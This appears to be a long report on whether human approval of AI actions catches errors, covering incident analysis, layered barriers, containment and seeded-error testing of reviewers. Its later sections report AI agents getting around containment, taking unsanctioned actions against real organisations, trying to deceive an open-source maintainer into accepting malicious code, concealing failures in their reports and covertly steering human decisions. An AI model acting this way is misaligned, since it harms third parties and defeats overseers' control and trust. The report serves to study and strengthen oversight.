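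Incident files cover only the errors that the approver let through. To calculate the catch rate, an organisation also needs to know how many errors the approver stopped. Without that number, a reader could easily conclude that human approval never works, and would reach the same conclusion about an automated check from its incident files.

The number of files does not settle the question either. In practice, only some missed errors come to light:

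incident files = errors × (1 − catch rate) × share of missed errors that come to light

If one in ten missed errors comes to light, 100 incident files imply that the approver missed 1,000 errors. The system could have made only those 1,000, or it could have made 20,000, of which she caught 95%.

The errors that get past a good approver also tend to be the hardest to notice. Suppose 900 of the original 1,000 errors are easy to notice and 100 are hard. A good approver catches all the easy ones and half of the hard ones, while an inattentive one catches none.

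| | Good approver | Inattentive approver |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 950 | 0 |
| Incident files | 50 | 1,000 |
| Files that say a human approved the error | 100% | 100% |
| Files that contain an easy error | 0% | 90% |

An investigator who examines the good approver's 50 files may correctly find that she had little chance of catching the error in each one, but it would be a mistake to infer the same about the other 950. Incident files can still contain useful evidence, as the last row shows. If most of the errors in them were easy to notice, the approver was probably missing many errors. Hindsight makes errors look easier to notice than they were, so somebody who does not know which items were wrong should judge how hard each one was.

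A single file can still show that the approver's screen could not have revealed one kind of error, such as the false database entry behind the Minab strike.

### The substitution test

To decide whether an incident was due to the individual approver, investigators can imagine someone else in her place, with comparable training and experience, the same information and time, and no knowledge of what will happen. If this person would probably have acted the same way, replacing or punishing the approver will not prevent the next incident. The psychologist James Reason popularised this substitution test in 1997 and credited it to Neil Johnston.

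The housing agency could run the test by giving ten caseworkers from another office an ordinary morning's claims, including the disputed one, with the original screen and time limits. If eight of them approve the disputed claim, the first caseworker's mistake was a normal response to her situation. Ten people provide only a rough estimate, because eight approvals out of ten are consistent with a true approval rate of about 44% to 97%. But the result would still be more reliable than asking colleagues whether they would have caught an error they already know about.

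Whether another operator would have done what Vasquez did in Tempe depends on which behaviour the investigator tests. Another operator would probably have looked away at times, because the job required it and attention fades. It is much less clear that they would have looked down for a third of the trip. The managers' rare checks had caught 18 other operators using phones, so Vasquez was not unique, but nobody knows how common phone use was.

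This uncertainty points to a weakness in the substitution test. If everyone in an office approves claims without reading them, a caseworker who does the same will pass. Kroll and colleagues discuss "normalization of deviance", a term the sociologist Diane Vaughan developed while studying the Challenger space shuttle disaster to describe how an organisation comes to accept departures from safe practice. Passing the test would correctly show that the problem is not specific to one caseworker, but it would not make the practice acceptable. A court deciding negligence asks what a reasonable person would have done, which can be more than colleagues usually do.

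### When blaming the approver is fair

Blaming an approver is fair if she could have noticed the error with the information and time she had, was free to refuse without being punished, and fell clearly short of what a careful colleague would have done. It is also fair if she knowingly broke a rule she could reasonably have followed, for example by writing a script to click Approve for her. A low average influence on outcomes, as measured by Douer and Meyer's model, does not excuse such a lapse.

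Ryan and colleagues endorse a "just culture", in which staff can report incidents without fear of blame. If caseworkers expect punishment for honest mistakes, they will have good reason to keep quiet about near misses, and the agency will lose evidence that it can't get from its incident files.

Investigators can also blame the approver without blaming her managers any less. When Awad's participants judged two human drivers who had both failed, they gave each a rating of 74 rather than splitting a fixed amount of blame between them. Vasquez can be responsible for looking away while Uber is responsible for building a test programme in which looking away could be fatal.

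In the original housing case, blaming the caseworker would be unfair because she could not see the payslips and Return only sent the claim back to the same software. Blaming her would still be hard to justify if the payslips were on her screen but she had 58 seconds for each claim. But if she had 20 claims a day, recent training on four-weekly pay, and a colleague who reworked everything she returned, and she still approved the refusal without looking at the payslips, she would deserve some of the blame for the eviction.

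## Designing oversight that does not rest on one signature

Before another claimant is evicted, the housing agency can ask, as an investigator would, what the approver can see, how long she has, whether she can refuse, and what else will stop an error she misses. She will catch more errors if she can see more, has more time and can refuse, but she will still miss some. The agency's original design had no other check to stop them.

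The harm that gets through depends on more than her catch rate:

expected harm = N × p × (share of errors that every barrier misses) × (average harm per missed error)

A caseworker with a catch rate of 30% misses 70% of errors. The agency could cut the expected harm to a tenth of its current level by raising her catch rate to 93%, but probably no training course could achieve that. It could get the same result by paying the landlord until any appeal is over, if that prevented nine-tenths of the harm from a wrong refusal.

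### Ranking the fixes

Hospitals use root cause analysis to learn why errors happened, but with inconsistent results, according to the *Patient Safety Essentials Toolkit* (2019) from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI). IHI renamed the process Root Cause Analyses and Actions, or RCA2, because an investigation prevents errors only if someone acts on it. RCA2 includes an action hierarchy, based on tools from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, that ranks corrective actions by strength. The last column of the table applies the hierarchy to the housing agency.

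| Strength | Typical actions | Hospital example | Housing agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Physical changes, forcing functions, simpler processes | Tubing that fits only the correct connector | Software that cannot stop rent payments during an appeal |
| Intermediate | Redundancy, lighter workloads, software changes, checklists | Two nurses calculate a high-risk dose independently | Two caseworkers each calculate the income from the payslips |
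| Weaker | Double checks, warnings, new policies, training | One person calculates a dose and another reviews it | A second caseworker signs the recommended refusal |

A forcing function is a design feature that makes the wrong action impossible, or blocks the next step until somebody has met a condition. It ranks high because it works the same way at the end of a long shift as at the start. Weaker actions rely on a person remembering and paying attention every time. A warning label competes with every other label for attention, and a training course doesn't change the screen or the queue. *Using the hierarchy of intervention effectiveness to improve the quality of recommendations* (Lan et al., 2025) describes a similar ranking and adds that people cannot be expected to compensate for weak systems.

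The two dosage examples are similar but rank differently. When two nurses calculate a dose separately, their answers will differ if either makes a slip. A colleague who reviews a finished calculation has already seen the answer, and the *Action Hierarchy Tool* from CMPA, the association that defends Canadian doctors in legal cases, lists this kind of review among the weaker actions. Most AI approval steps resemble that review. Asking the approver for her own answer first (cognitive forcing) makes the step more like the stronger method of separate calculation, although experiments on it had mixed results.

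IHI asks review teams to find at least one stronger or intermediate action for every cause, and to give each action a named owner and a deadline. It accepts weaker actions as temporary measures. The same rule appears in *Guidelines for development of strong corrective actions* from the Joint Commission, which accredits many American hospitals. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* describes a hospital that had a second error within months of reviewing the first, after adopting an action plan that consisted largely of education and policy changes. One case can't prove that a stronger plan would have worked, but the hierarchy predicts this outcome.

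The ranking is based mostly on reasoning about how fixes fail, and it doesn't include catch rates. A shower chair with safety straps, one of IHI's stronger actions, doesn't protect patients if the straps take so long to fasten that nurses leave them undone. Another of the stronger actions is for hospital software to automatically flag an abnormal chest X-ray to the patient's own doctor after the patient goes home, and to require the doctor to acknowledge it. The flag is an improvement, but a busy doctor can acknowledge it as thoughtlessly as a caseworker clicks Approve.

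### Limiting what an error can do

The strongest option is to remove the dangerous capability. The agency's AI system needs to read claims and recommend decisions, but it doesn't need the power to stop a payment. If the agency withdraws that power, a wrong recommendation can still cause a wrong refusal, but it can't by itself stop a payment that someone relies on for rent.

When a system needs to act, its owner can make the action reversible, but reversal depends on somebody discovering the error in time. A claimant will usually notice a refusal letter within days, so delaying the refusal by a month would give most people a chance to object. The same delay would be little help to someone the system had wrongly added to a fraud list, because nobody would have told them. Some actions, such as publishing medical records or firing a missile, cannot be reversed.

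An organisation can also limit the scale of an action. Suppose a faulty update makes the housing system wrongly recommend 300 refusals overnight, all for the same reason. If the software allows only 20 refusals for the same reason and holds the rest until somebody has investigated the pattern, the other 280 claimants are protected even if the caseworker approved the first 20.

### Checks that fail for different reasons

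The agency could also write a short program that flags any claim with two paydays in one calendar month. This check would have caught the original error every time, at almost no cost, but it would catch no other kind of error. The agency therefore needs several such checks, which are most useful together if they miss different errors.

Reliability engineers use a simple approximation called the beta-factor model. If two checks each miss a share m of errors, and a fraction β of those misses comes from a weakness they have in common, then

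P(both miss) ≈ βm + [(1 − β)m]²

If each check misses 10% of errors (m = 10%) and the two have no common weakness, 1% of errors get past both. If a fifth of each check's misses come from a common weakness, that rises to 2.6%. A third check of the same kind lowers it only to about 2.05%, and adding more can't bring it below 2%, the share of errors that the common weakness lets through.

A second language model that reads the same payslips may well mistake four-weekly pay for monthly pay, as the first one did. The short program can't make that mistake because it only compares dates, though it would fail if the employer had entered a wrong date. Two checks with unrelated weaknesses, even crude ones, protect the agency better than two sophisticated checks that miss the same errors.

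### Fewer approvals and better conditions for them

Automatic checks can also select the claims a person needs to review. Suppose they flag four of the day's five wrong recommendations, along with 25 of the 495 sound ones. The caseworker now has 29 claims to review instead of 500, which gives her over 16 minutes for each. About 14% of the recommendations she reviews are wrong, compared with 1% of the full set.

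If she catches 85% of the four errors she sees, as the signal detection model predicted for an error rate of 10%, she stops 3.4 of the day's five errors instead of 1.5. The fifth goes through unseen. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a refusal may need real human involvement even when no check has flagged it, so the agency may have to give her every refusal and use the flags to decide which ones get the 16 minutes.

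For the few approvals that remain, the approver needs independent evidence such as the payslips, enough time to read it, and the freedom to refuse without penalty. She should also be able to refer doubts to a named colleague. If she suspects that an employer has reported the wrong wage, for example, that colleague should be able to telephone the employer, and rent payments should continue until the colleague replies.

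*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends that developers add deliberate friction at important moments and help users recover their understanding of what an agent has been doing. It recommends that organisations using agents rotate approvers, train them to recognise fatigue and preserve their professional skills. Fatigue training is a weaker action in the hierarchy, while rotation changes the job itself.

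The job must also be one that a competent person will do well for months. In the grading workshops run by Faas and colleagues, participants were more positive about looking for the kinds of mistake the AI tended to make, and about settling borderline grades fairly, than about checking every answer. They wanted a clear role, insight into the system, a meaningful contribution, and contact with other overseers. Such a job is closer to reviewing 29 doubtful claims a day than 500 routine ones, though the researchers did not measure in these workshops whether it leads people to catch more errors.

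### Letting an agent earn its freedom

Under graduated autonomy, an AI agent starts with little freedom and gains more as evidence of its reliability grows. At first it might only suggest actions. Later it acts after approval, then acts alone where somebody can undo the result, and finally acts freely within fixed limits. The organisation sets the level separately for each type of action, so the same agent might correct spelling by itself but need approval to email a customer.

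The evidence takes longer to collect than people expect. If somebody has properly checked n actions and found no errors, the true error rate is below 3/n at 95% confidence. An approval counts toward n only if the approver actually checked the action. It takes 300 checked actions without an error to show that the rate is below 1%, and 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. An agent that makes 20 database changes a month would need over 12 years to reach 3,000. For rare and consequential actions, a good record therefore cannot justify removing the other barriers.

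The level must also be able to fall, because a new version of the model may behave differently from the version that the record covers. An old version may also behave differently with a new tool.

### Redesigning a database change

In a hypothetical case, an engineer at an online shop asks a coding agent to delete 300 test accounts from the live database. The agent treats any account with no recorded login as a test account. But the shop only began recording logins in 2023, and 41,000 customers who joined before then have not logged in since. The agent asks the engineer for permission to "remove inactive test accounts". It is her sixtieth prompt of the day, and she approves it in eight seconds. Because the agent has administrator rights, the database deletes all 41,300 accounts at once. Restoring the previous night's backup takes six hours and loses the day's orders.

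After the incident, the shop first takes away the agent's administrator rights. The agent can now work on a test copy with personal details masked, and can propose changes to the live database, but only a separate deployment program can make them. That program closes accounts in batches of 50, an hour apart, and erases them 30 days later. Until then an engineer can reopen them in a minute.

The shop then adds two automatic checks. In the first, the deployment program tries each command on the test copy and counts the affected accounts. The written request gives the number as 300, so the program stops if the count is above 330. The data team wrote the second check, which blocks any change that would close an account with a paid order. Either check would have stopped the original command. The first check fails if someone writes the wrong number in the request, and the second fails if the order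 records are wrong, so one mistake is unlikely to defeat both.

| Investigator's question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| What could the approver see? | The agent's one-line description | The command, the count from the trial run and 20 randomly chosen accounts |
| How long did she have? | Eight seconds, among 60 prompts | Up to an hour, for one change a day |
| Could she refuse? | Yes, but the unfinished task stayed with her | Yes, and a database administrator takes it over |
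| What else would have stopped the error? | Nothing | Narrow permissions, two automatic checks, small batches and a 30-day undo |

The count and the 20 accounts come from the database, because an agent's report of its own work may be wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which agents misstated the reasons for their actions or concealed failures in their reports.

A subtler mistake would pass both checks. Suppose the command closes 288 test accounts and 12 accounts belonging to real customers who have never bought anything. The count is 300 and there are no paid orders. The approver's random sample has about a 57% chance of containing at least one of the 12, and she then has to notice it. If she doesn't, the first batch will close about two real accounts. Those customers may complain, and the shop can reopen all 12 within the month. The approver is still useful in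 this design, but the shop no longer loses customers if she is tired and misses the mistake.

### The maintainer who refused

In July 2026, a human approval helped to contain an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models. It gave the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters to find out what the models could do. In ten runs, agents took unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

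In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and to deceive its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence that any of the actions caused real-world harm.

Open-source maintainers usually make approval decisions under much better conditions than the caseworker does. They can read the code, they rarely owe a stranger a quick answer, and if they do nothing, the code stays out. The approval step worked here, and the maintainer refused the code. AISI nevertheless judged that the margin of success had been narrow in several cases, because it rested on human vigilance rather than on a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. One refusal is also weak evidence of how often maintainers would catch such code, since another maintainer might have accepted it.

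AISI's own monitoring caught the activity late. The behaviour began on 25 July, but the security team did not receive an alert about unusual data transfers until the 28th. The team then contained the incident within about an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring because nobody had built a system to watch the test as it ran. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a warning from the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that detection after the fact will not be enough.

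The institute is now adding fine-grained network controls, which it already used in its other evaluations, and monitoring that can block an action during a test. It is also checking that agents can solve each task in the intended way, because a faulty prompt had led some of them to conclude that they couldn't. These changes all take effect before anyone outside has to watch for problems. AISI admits that it was too slow to revisit its decision to allow open internet access as models improved, and graduated autonomy fails in the same way when nobody reviews the levels.

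AISI cautions against reading too much into a few events under unusual conditions, and it can't yet say to what extent the agents believed they were in a fictional test. These uncertainties don't make it any safer to depend on the maintainer's vigilance.

### How OpenAI changed its containment

OpenAI had similar incidents with its own research models. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that in July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations got around the restrictions meant to isolate them and reached systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded that it could not rely on isolation alone, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the company's policy.

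A second incident, in September, shows why a person's attention may not be enough even when an alert works. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that a research model found a way past its internet restrictions. The monitoring system detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically as expected. This left staff confused about whether it should stop, and it continued for about two and a half hours until someone shut it down by hand. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

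OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes several layers of protection. Models in frontier training have no live internet access and run with restricted permissions behind several network boundaries. OpenAI's strongest models continually attack this containment to find its gaps. Each model undergoes a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. People therefore still approve the most important decisions, but only a few times per model.

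Another layer is a central stop system. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes one that halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Each research job has an identity number, and the software that runs the model checks whether that job still has permission before generating anything. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that OpenAI put the check there because the code of individual research jobs is scattered and changes often. The system also "fails closed", meaning it refuses every request if it breaks down.

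The 35 seconds start only when a person or system decides to stop the job, as CIOL points out, but much of the delay in September came before that decision. For that earlier stage, OpenAI expects teams to pause an activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. By that standard, the September run went on about two hours too long. In its training guidelines, the company goes further and proposes that an urgent alert should page a person and pause the run at the same time, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The person then decides whether to resume, so a slow or confused answer wastes computing time instead of compromising safety.

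OpenAI and AISI arrived at much the same remedies, but they can't apply them to the same extent. AISI needs some internet access to make its tests realistic, so it is restricting that access instead of ending it. OpenAI can train models without a live connection, but its staff later let them use the wider internet, internal messages and company code. At that stage OpenAI relies more on the model's training and on monitoring, because a model without any access would be of little use to staff.

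The evidence that these measures work comes from OpenAI itself, which has not published how often it has used the stop system or how many of those stops followed false alerts. The company also wants every frontier training run to be supported by a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence that the risks are acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that it will be hard to make such arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

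### What the extra barriers cost

Every barrier adds expense or delay. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model output it covers, and says that its safety process slows releases. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that customers will not pay for it. The online shop would need weeks to build its deployment program, and a change that used to take seconds would then take most of a working day.

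For the housing agency, the main expense is the rent it pays during appeals. Suppose it correctly refuses 200 claims a month and a tenth of those claimants appeal. If each appeal takes two months and rent is 700 euros a month, the agency pays 28,000 euros for each month's refusals and may not recover all of it. It has to weigh that expense against the homes people would otherwise lose through wrong refusals.

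Failing closed isn't always safe either. When OpenAI's stop system breaks down, research halts and nobody gets hurt. If the housing software stopped all payments whenever a check failed, it would cause the harm the check was meant to prevent. The designer has to decide which state is harmless for each action, and in emergency medicine there may be no harmless state, because waiting also injures people.

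Automatic checks can also create false confidence. Some staff at Centcom reportedly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence, and an engineer who knows about the shop's two checks may read her 20 sample accounts less carefully. Listing on her screen what the checks don't cover would help, although such a notice is itself a weaker action. A more reliable precaution is to design the undo and the batch limits as if the checks and the approver might both fail.

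### Should people leave the loop?

Some engineers and vendors, including Amazon's Eric Brandwine, would drop the approval of individual actions and rely on other barriers. Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code gives them a strong argument. Its automatic check would miss 11 out of 100 dangerous commands. If a person also answered every prompt and caught dangerous commands at the human testers' rate of 13.6%, she would stop one or two of those 11, assuming they were no harder for her to spot than the rest. She would also be interrupted all day and be recorded as having approved the other nine or ten.

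Removing an approver who catches almost nothing is also fairer to her, because she can no longer become a moral crumple zone, blamed for failures she had little control over. The company then has to justify its permissions and checks without pointing to her approval.

But the 13.6% comes from one-line prompts in the middle of a coding session. It doesn't apply to a database engineer who reviews one change a day, with a trial run and an hour to think. A person may also know things that nobody told the software, such as that the company needs those old accounts as evidence in a lawsuit. For some decisions, such as the housing refusals, the law may require a person anyway.

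The case for removing approval is strong for actions that are frequent, limited in scale and easy to undo, and weak for those that are rare and permanent. It also depends on the other barriers existing. Brandwine's proposal includes them, but users who switch off permission checks may not have put anything in their place. If the shop's engineer had done that while the agent still had administrator rights, the agent would still have deleted the 41,300 accounts, eight seconds sooner.

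## Testing whether human approval catches errors

The housing agency can redesign the whole process and still not know how many errors its caseworkers catch, because its incident files leave out the errors they stopped. Green wanted agencies to have evidence of how well people catch errors before adopting an algorithm. An agency that already uses one can still collect this evidence before the next eviction. The most direct way is to seed known errors among the cases and count how many the caseworkers reject.

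### Planting errors in the queue

Suppose 20 caseworkers each handle 500 claims a day. To build test cases, a small team that does not report to their managers collects wrong recommendations found through appeals and complaints. It changes the names, addresses and employers, and builds a complete file for each claim, because a claimant with no old letters in the archive would stand out. The collection should include omissions, such as a disability supplement that the system never mentioned. Appeals mostly expose errors that claimants notice, so the team also re-examines some old files to find the others.

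Software then places each seeded claim at a random point in a random caseworker's queue, so it may come up in the last hour on a Friday. The caseworkers know that the agency plants errors, but not when.

A seeded claim must never take effect. The agency lists seeded claims in a register that caseworkers can't see, and the software checks it after a caseworker clicks and before it prints a letter or changes a payment. Every evening somebody compares the register with the day's letters. Invented claimants are safer than copies linked to real files, because if this safeguard fails, a copy could stop a real person's rent payment.

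The team has to count both the seeded claims the caseworker returns and the real claims she returns needlessly, because she could catch every seed by returning all 500 claims. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* sets out the four possible outcomes for an airport screener, who can likewise be right or wrong about both dangerous and harmless bags. The caseworker's reason for returning a claim matters too. If she returns a seeded claim because a signature is missing, she hasn't noticed the four-weekly pay.

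One round of seeding tests one team using one screen and one version of the AI system. The agency should repeat it when any of these changes, although Langer and colleagues consider the right frequency an open problem.

### Fictional weapons in real luggage

Airports have tested their staff this way for more than 20 years. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, and many countries require it. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that the method also lets screeners see threats more often and gives them feedback they would otherwise almost never get. At many airports, European rules bar screeners who score too low from screening until they complete extra training and pass a test.

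At the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners spotted 88% of the fictional threats. The researchers then asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the images for realism. About a third looked unrealistic, after the researchers adjusted the results to match the airport's usual mix of hits and misses. Some weapons seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and some guns lay on top of a small purse, an implausible hiding place. The problem affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag or suitcase.

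Unrealistic threats are generally easier to spot, so 88% probably overstates the share of real weapons the screeners would find. But screeners who do well on fictional threats also tend to do well on a separate certification test. The scores are therefore better for comparing screeners than for estimating the true catch rate.

Undercover tests can produce very different results. In 2015 ABC News reported that testers from the US Department of Homeland Security had carried banned items through American checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Those tests covered the whole checkpoint, including body searches, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But they show how much a result can depend on who designs the test and how hard they try to get past the staff.

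Real bombs are so rare that it is hard to measure whether the projections help screeners find them, but laboratory evidence is encouraging. In 2007 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped volunteers keep a better threshold for reporting them when targets later became rare.

This benefit complicates measurement. If the agency planted five errors a day among a caseworker's 500 claims, it would double the error rate to about 2%. In the signal detection model, her catch rate would rise from 30% to 47% as she adjusted, and her needless returns would rise from about 10 a day to 27. The agency might welcome that change, but it wouldn't learn how she normally performs. To learn that, it has to plant errors rarely, perhaps one per caseworker each week. With 20 caseworkers, it would still have 60 results in three weeks.

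### How many seeds are enough

If caseworkers miss a share m of errors, the chance that they catch all n seeds is (1 − m)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5% when m is about 3/n. So if they catch all n, the agency can say with 95% confidence that the true miss rate is below about 3/n.

If caseworkers catch all 30 seeds, the agency can therefore conclude only that their miss rate is below 10%. It needs about 60 seeds without a miss to show a rate below 5%, and about 300 to show one below 1%. A single miss among 60 raises the upper limit to nearly 8%, and the agency would then need 93 seeds with no further misses to get below 5%. If caseworkers miss six of 60, their catch rate in the test is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 79% to 96%.

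These figures describe the office as a whole. With 60 seeds, each of the 20 caseworkers sees three, and someone who normally catches 70% of errors has a 34% chance of catching all three. The samples are also small if the 60 seeds are split evenly among ten kinds of error. Catching all six errors in four-weekly pay, for example, is still consistent with missing up to 39% of such errors. The agency should therefore use most of its seeds on the errors that could do the most harm.

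### What staff can learn about the seeds

All these calculations assume that the seeds resemble real errors, and planting more seeds doesn't make that assumption safer. The agency can plant only the kinds of error it knows about. For example, nobody would have thought to test for misread four-weekly pay until somebody noticed the system making that mistake.

Caseworkers may also learn to recognise the seeded errors, perhaps because the invented employers have unfamiliar names or because all the files have the same creation date. The agency can check by showing a few caseworkers a mixture of seeded and real errors and asking which are which. If they do clearly better than guessing, the seeded errors need to be harder to recognise. Even without such clues, people may be more careful when they suspect a test. Seeded tests plausibly overstate how well people detect real errors for this reason,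 according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research.

Staff may reasonably resent an employer who tries to trick them. The agency should explain the programme before it starts, agree with staff representatives how it will use the results, and leave seeded claims out of productivity targets. It shouldn't discipline anyone over three seeded claims, because chance strongly affects such a small sample. Extra training would be fair for a caseworker who repeatedly misses errors that colleagues catch under the same conditions. If nearly everyone misses them, the screen or the queue is probably the cause.

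### Checking real approvals

Seeded errors may be unrealistic, so the agency also needs to look for real ones. It can draw a random sample of approved claims and have someone rework each one from the original evidence, without seeing the recommendation or the caseworker's decision.

Reworking a sample of approvals takes a lot of work when errors are rare. In 20 working days, the caseworker with 500 claims a day sees 10,000, of which 100 are wrong. She catches 30 and approves the other 70, but the agency knows only about the 30. Suppose it reworks 500 of her approvals, which takes about 42 hours at five minutes each, and finds four errors. Her approvals could then contain from about 20 to 200 errors in total, so her catch rate could be from 13% to 59%. Planting 60 errors would give a narrower range for less work, but only for the kinds of error the agency planted.

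*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes something similar for AI companies. They would track defects in AI-generated work, including random samples of it, and record whether anyone found each defect during human review, after review but before use, or only once the work was in use. This measure misses defects that nobody ever finds, which makes the review look better than it is. A manager could also improve the figures by choosing easy files for the sample, so somebody else should draw it.

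### Refusal rates and decision times

Refusal rates are easy to collect but can be misleading. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software built and tested by AI, recommends comparing how often people override a machine with how often the machine is wrong. It argues that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors isn't reviewing at all. That is too strong, since the dairy operator was right to follow every alert. A mismatch between the two rates is a good reason to investigate, but turning the comparison into a quota would work poorly. If the agency required caseworkers to return 3% of claims, they could simply pick the ones that took the least time to return.

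Decision times also reveal little about accuracy once reviewers have had enough time to read the file. In one user study in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find an AI agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but didn't meaningfully affect their accuracy. An organisation that measured only decision times could have mistaken the faster decisions for better oversight or more careless work.

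An average review time can also hide sensible behaviour. A caseworker who spends 20 seconds on simple claims and ten minutes on doubtful ones may be using her time well. A rule requiring at least a minute for every claim would leave her less time for the doubtful ones.

### Drills and comparisons

Besides seeding errors to test whether approvers notice them, the agency could run drills to test what happens next. For example, it could have a caseworker refer a doubtful claim late in the afternoon, then check whether the named colleague answers and whether the rent payment continues.

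Pistillo and colleagues report that in OpenAI's September incident, a person was reviewing the alert within 18 minutes, yet the run went on for hours. That response would have passed a seeded test that ended when the person opened the alert. The staff were confused over whether to stop the run, which a drill might have exposed if it had continued until the run stopped.

Drills can also test how reviewers handle a sudden rise in alerts. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that if an incident produced 5,000 alerts and staff could review only 50 a week, reportedly the rate at Anthropic, the backlog would take years to clear. Anthropic could presumably review alerts faster in an emergency, and a drill would show how much faster. If managers know the date in advance, though, they can bring in extra reviewers and make the process look better than it is.

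The most complete test compares outcomes with and without the approver, because it also counts the mistakes she introduces. The agency could randomly exempt some claims from approval, but not refusals that might cost someone a home. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 1% to 0.7%, it would need nearly 15,000 claims in each group, and someone would have to determine the right answer for each one.

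An easier version uses claims the agency has already reworked. It compares the right answer for each claim with the system's recommendation and the final decision. If the recommendations were wrong in 12 cases and the final decisions in 15, the approvers probably aren't helping, although a difference of three could be chance. This method can't detect changes in other people's behaviour, such as developers testing the system less thoroughly because they expect a caseworker to catch its mistakes.

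### What to do with a poor result

Suppose the caseworkers catch 18 of 60 seeded errors. The agency should first find out why they missed the rest, and it can start by giving those claims to rested colleagues with five minutes for each. If the colleagues catch most of the errors, the problem is probably time or attention. If they miss them too, staff may lack the payslips or not know the rule.

Meanwhile, the agency has to plan for the catch rate it measured. The office handles 10,000 claims a day, of which 100 are wrong, so a catch rate of 30% leaves 70 errors a day for other barriers to deal with. If those barriers can't limit the harm, the agency should stop issuing refusals based on the system's recommendations until it has fixed the approval step and tested it again with new seeds. It should set the catch rate that triggers this pause before the test, so that a bad result can't influence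 the choice. Kasneci and Kasneci also recommend setting concrete failure thresholds for halting or withdrawing a system.

Caseworkers should see which errors they missed, because otherwise they can't learn from the test. The full results should go to someone who can change the software, staffing and targets, and to the senior managers or board members who accept the remaining risk. Line managers usually need only the results for their team. Regulators and auditors should see the method as well as the score, since approvers would score well on 60 easy seeded errors. The agency may have to keep some details from the public, because a list of errors that approvers usually miss would help people get fraudulent claims approved.

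The agency has a motive not to test its approval step, because a poor result may later become evidence in court. Not testing is also risky, since a court could ask why the agency relied on the step for years without finding out whether it worked. The agency would be in the worst position if it tested the step, found that reviewers caught only 30% of errors, and changed nothing.

### Proposals to test the people in the loop

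In July 2026 Kasneci and Kasneci proposed that organisations replace the claim that a human is in the loop with "explicit tests of reviewing power". An organisation would have to establish that its approvers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection to judge independently. It would also monitor review times, override rates and the share of seeded errors that approvers detect. Only the seeded errors directly test whether approvers catch mistakes. An organisation could thoroughly document these five conditions and still have a low catch rate, perhaps because it had overlooked another condition.

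*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes testing people's competence by periodically measuring how many seeded faults they catch without the machine's help. A fall in that number would give early warning that approvers were losing their skills.

Gaube and colleagues propose evaluating oversight as a whole. Their template covers the people who correct individual outputs, those who look for patterns and redesign the system, and those who enforce the rules. They tried it on four uses of AI. In the hiring example, they found that two people were both formally responsible for oversight, so each might leave a problem to the other. Testing with a seeded error would not necessarily have revealed this overlap. But a completed template only describes how oversight should work, and they leave open how to measure whether it works that way in practice.

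Pistillo and colleagues propose an overall measure of oversight for companies that use AI agents to develop AI. Testers would plant flaws, such as a code change that gives attackers a hidden way in, and count how many got past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. Checks that are each reasonable can still miss many flaws when combined. If monitors flag 90% of the flaws, a filter passes 80% of those to a person, and the person recognises 70% of what she sees, the process catches only about half of the flaws. At Anthropic, monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work a week and people review about 50, so the choice of those 50 probably matters more than how carefully people read them.

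They also suggest planting flawed proposals among the major decisions companies reserve for people, such as whether to release a model. They cite a trial in which people chose the option their AI agent was secretly promoting in 86% of cases. But such decisions are too rare to plant 60 flawed proposals among them, and a fake proposal for a major release would be hard to disguise. Exercises based on past decisions would be more practical but less realistic.

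Apollo Research has run seeded tests on automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, so it might gain work if governments adopted these measures. Apollo found no comparable public test, it says in its report, of the people who review what those monitors flag. Published research provides little evidence about them either. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most work on overseeing AI as conceptual or based on controlled studies of mostly artificial tasks.

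Testing every approval step this way would be expensive. Langer and colleagues note that it takes expertise in psychology and experiments, which small businesses often lack, and that results from one setting may not apply in another. They suggest combining the two approaches, for example by using a checklist first and an experiment where the checklist leaves doubt. A checklist can quickly expose a broken stop button or a missing payslip. But if an approval step is the main protection against serious harm, it should be tested with an experiment even if it passes the checklist.

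### What the AI companies' auditors will examine

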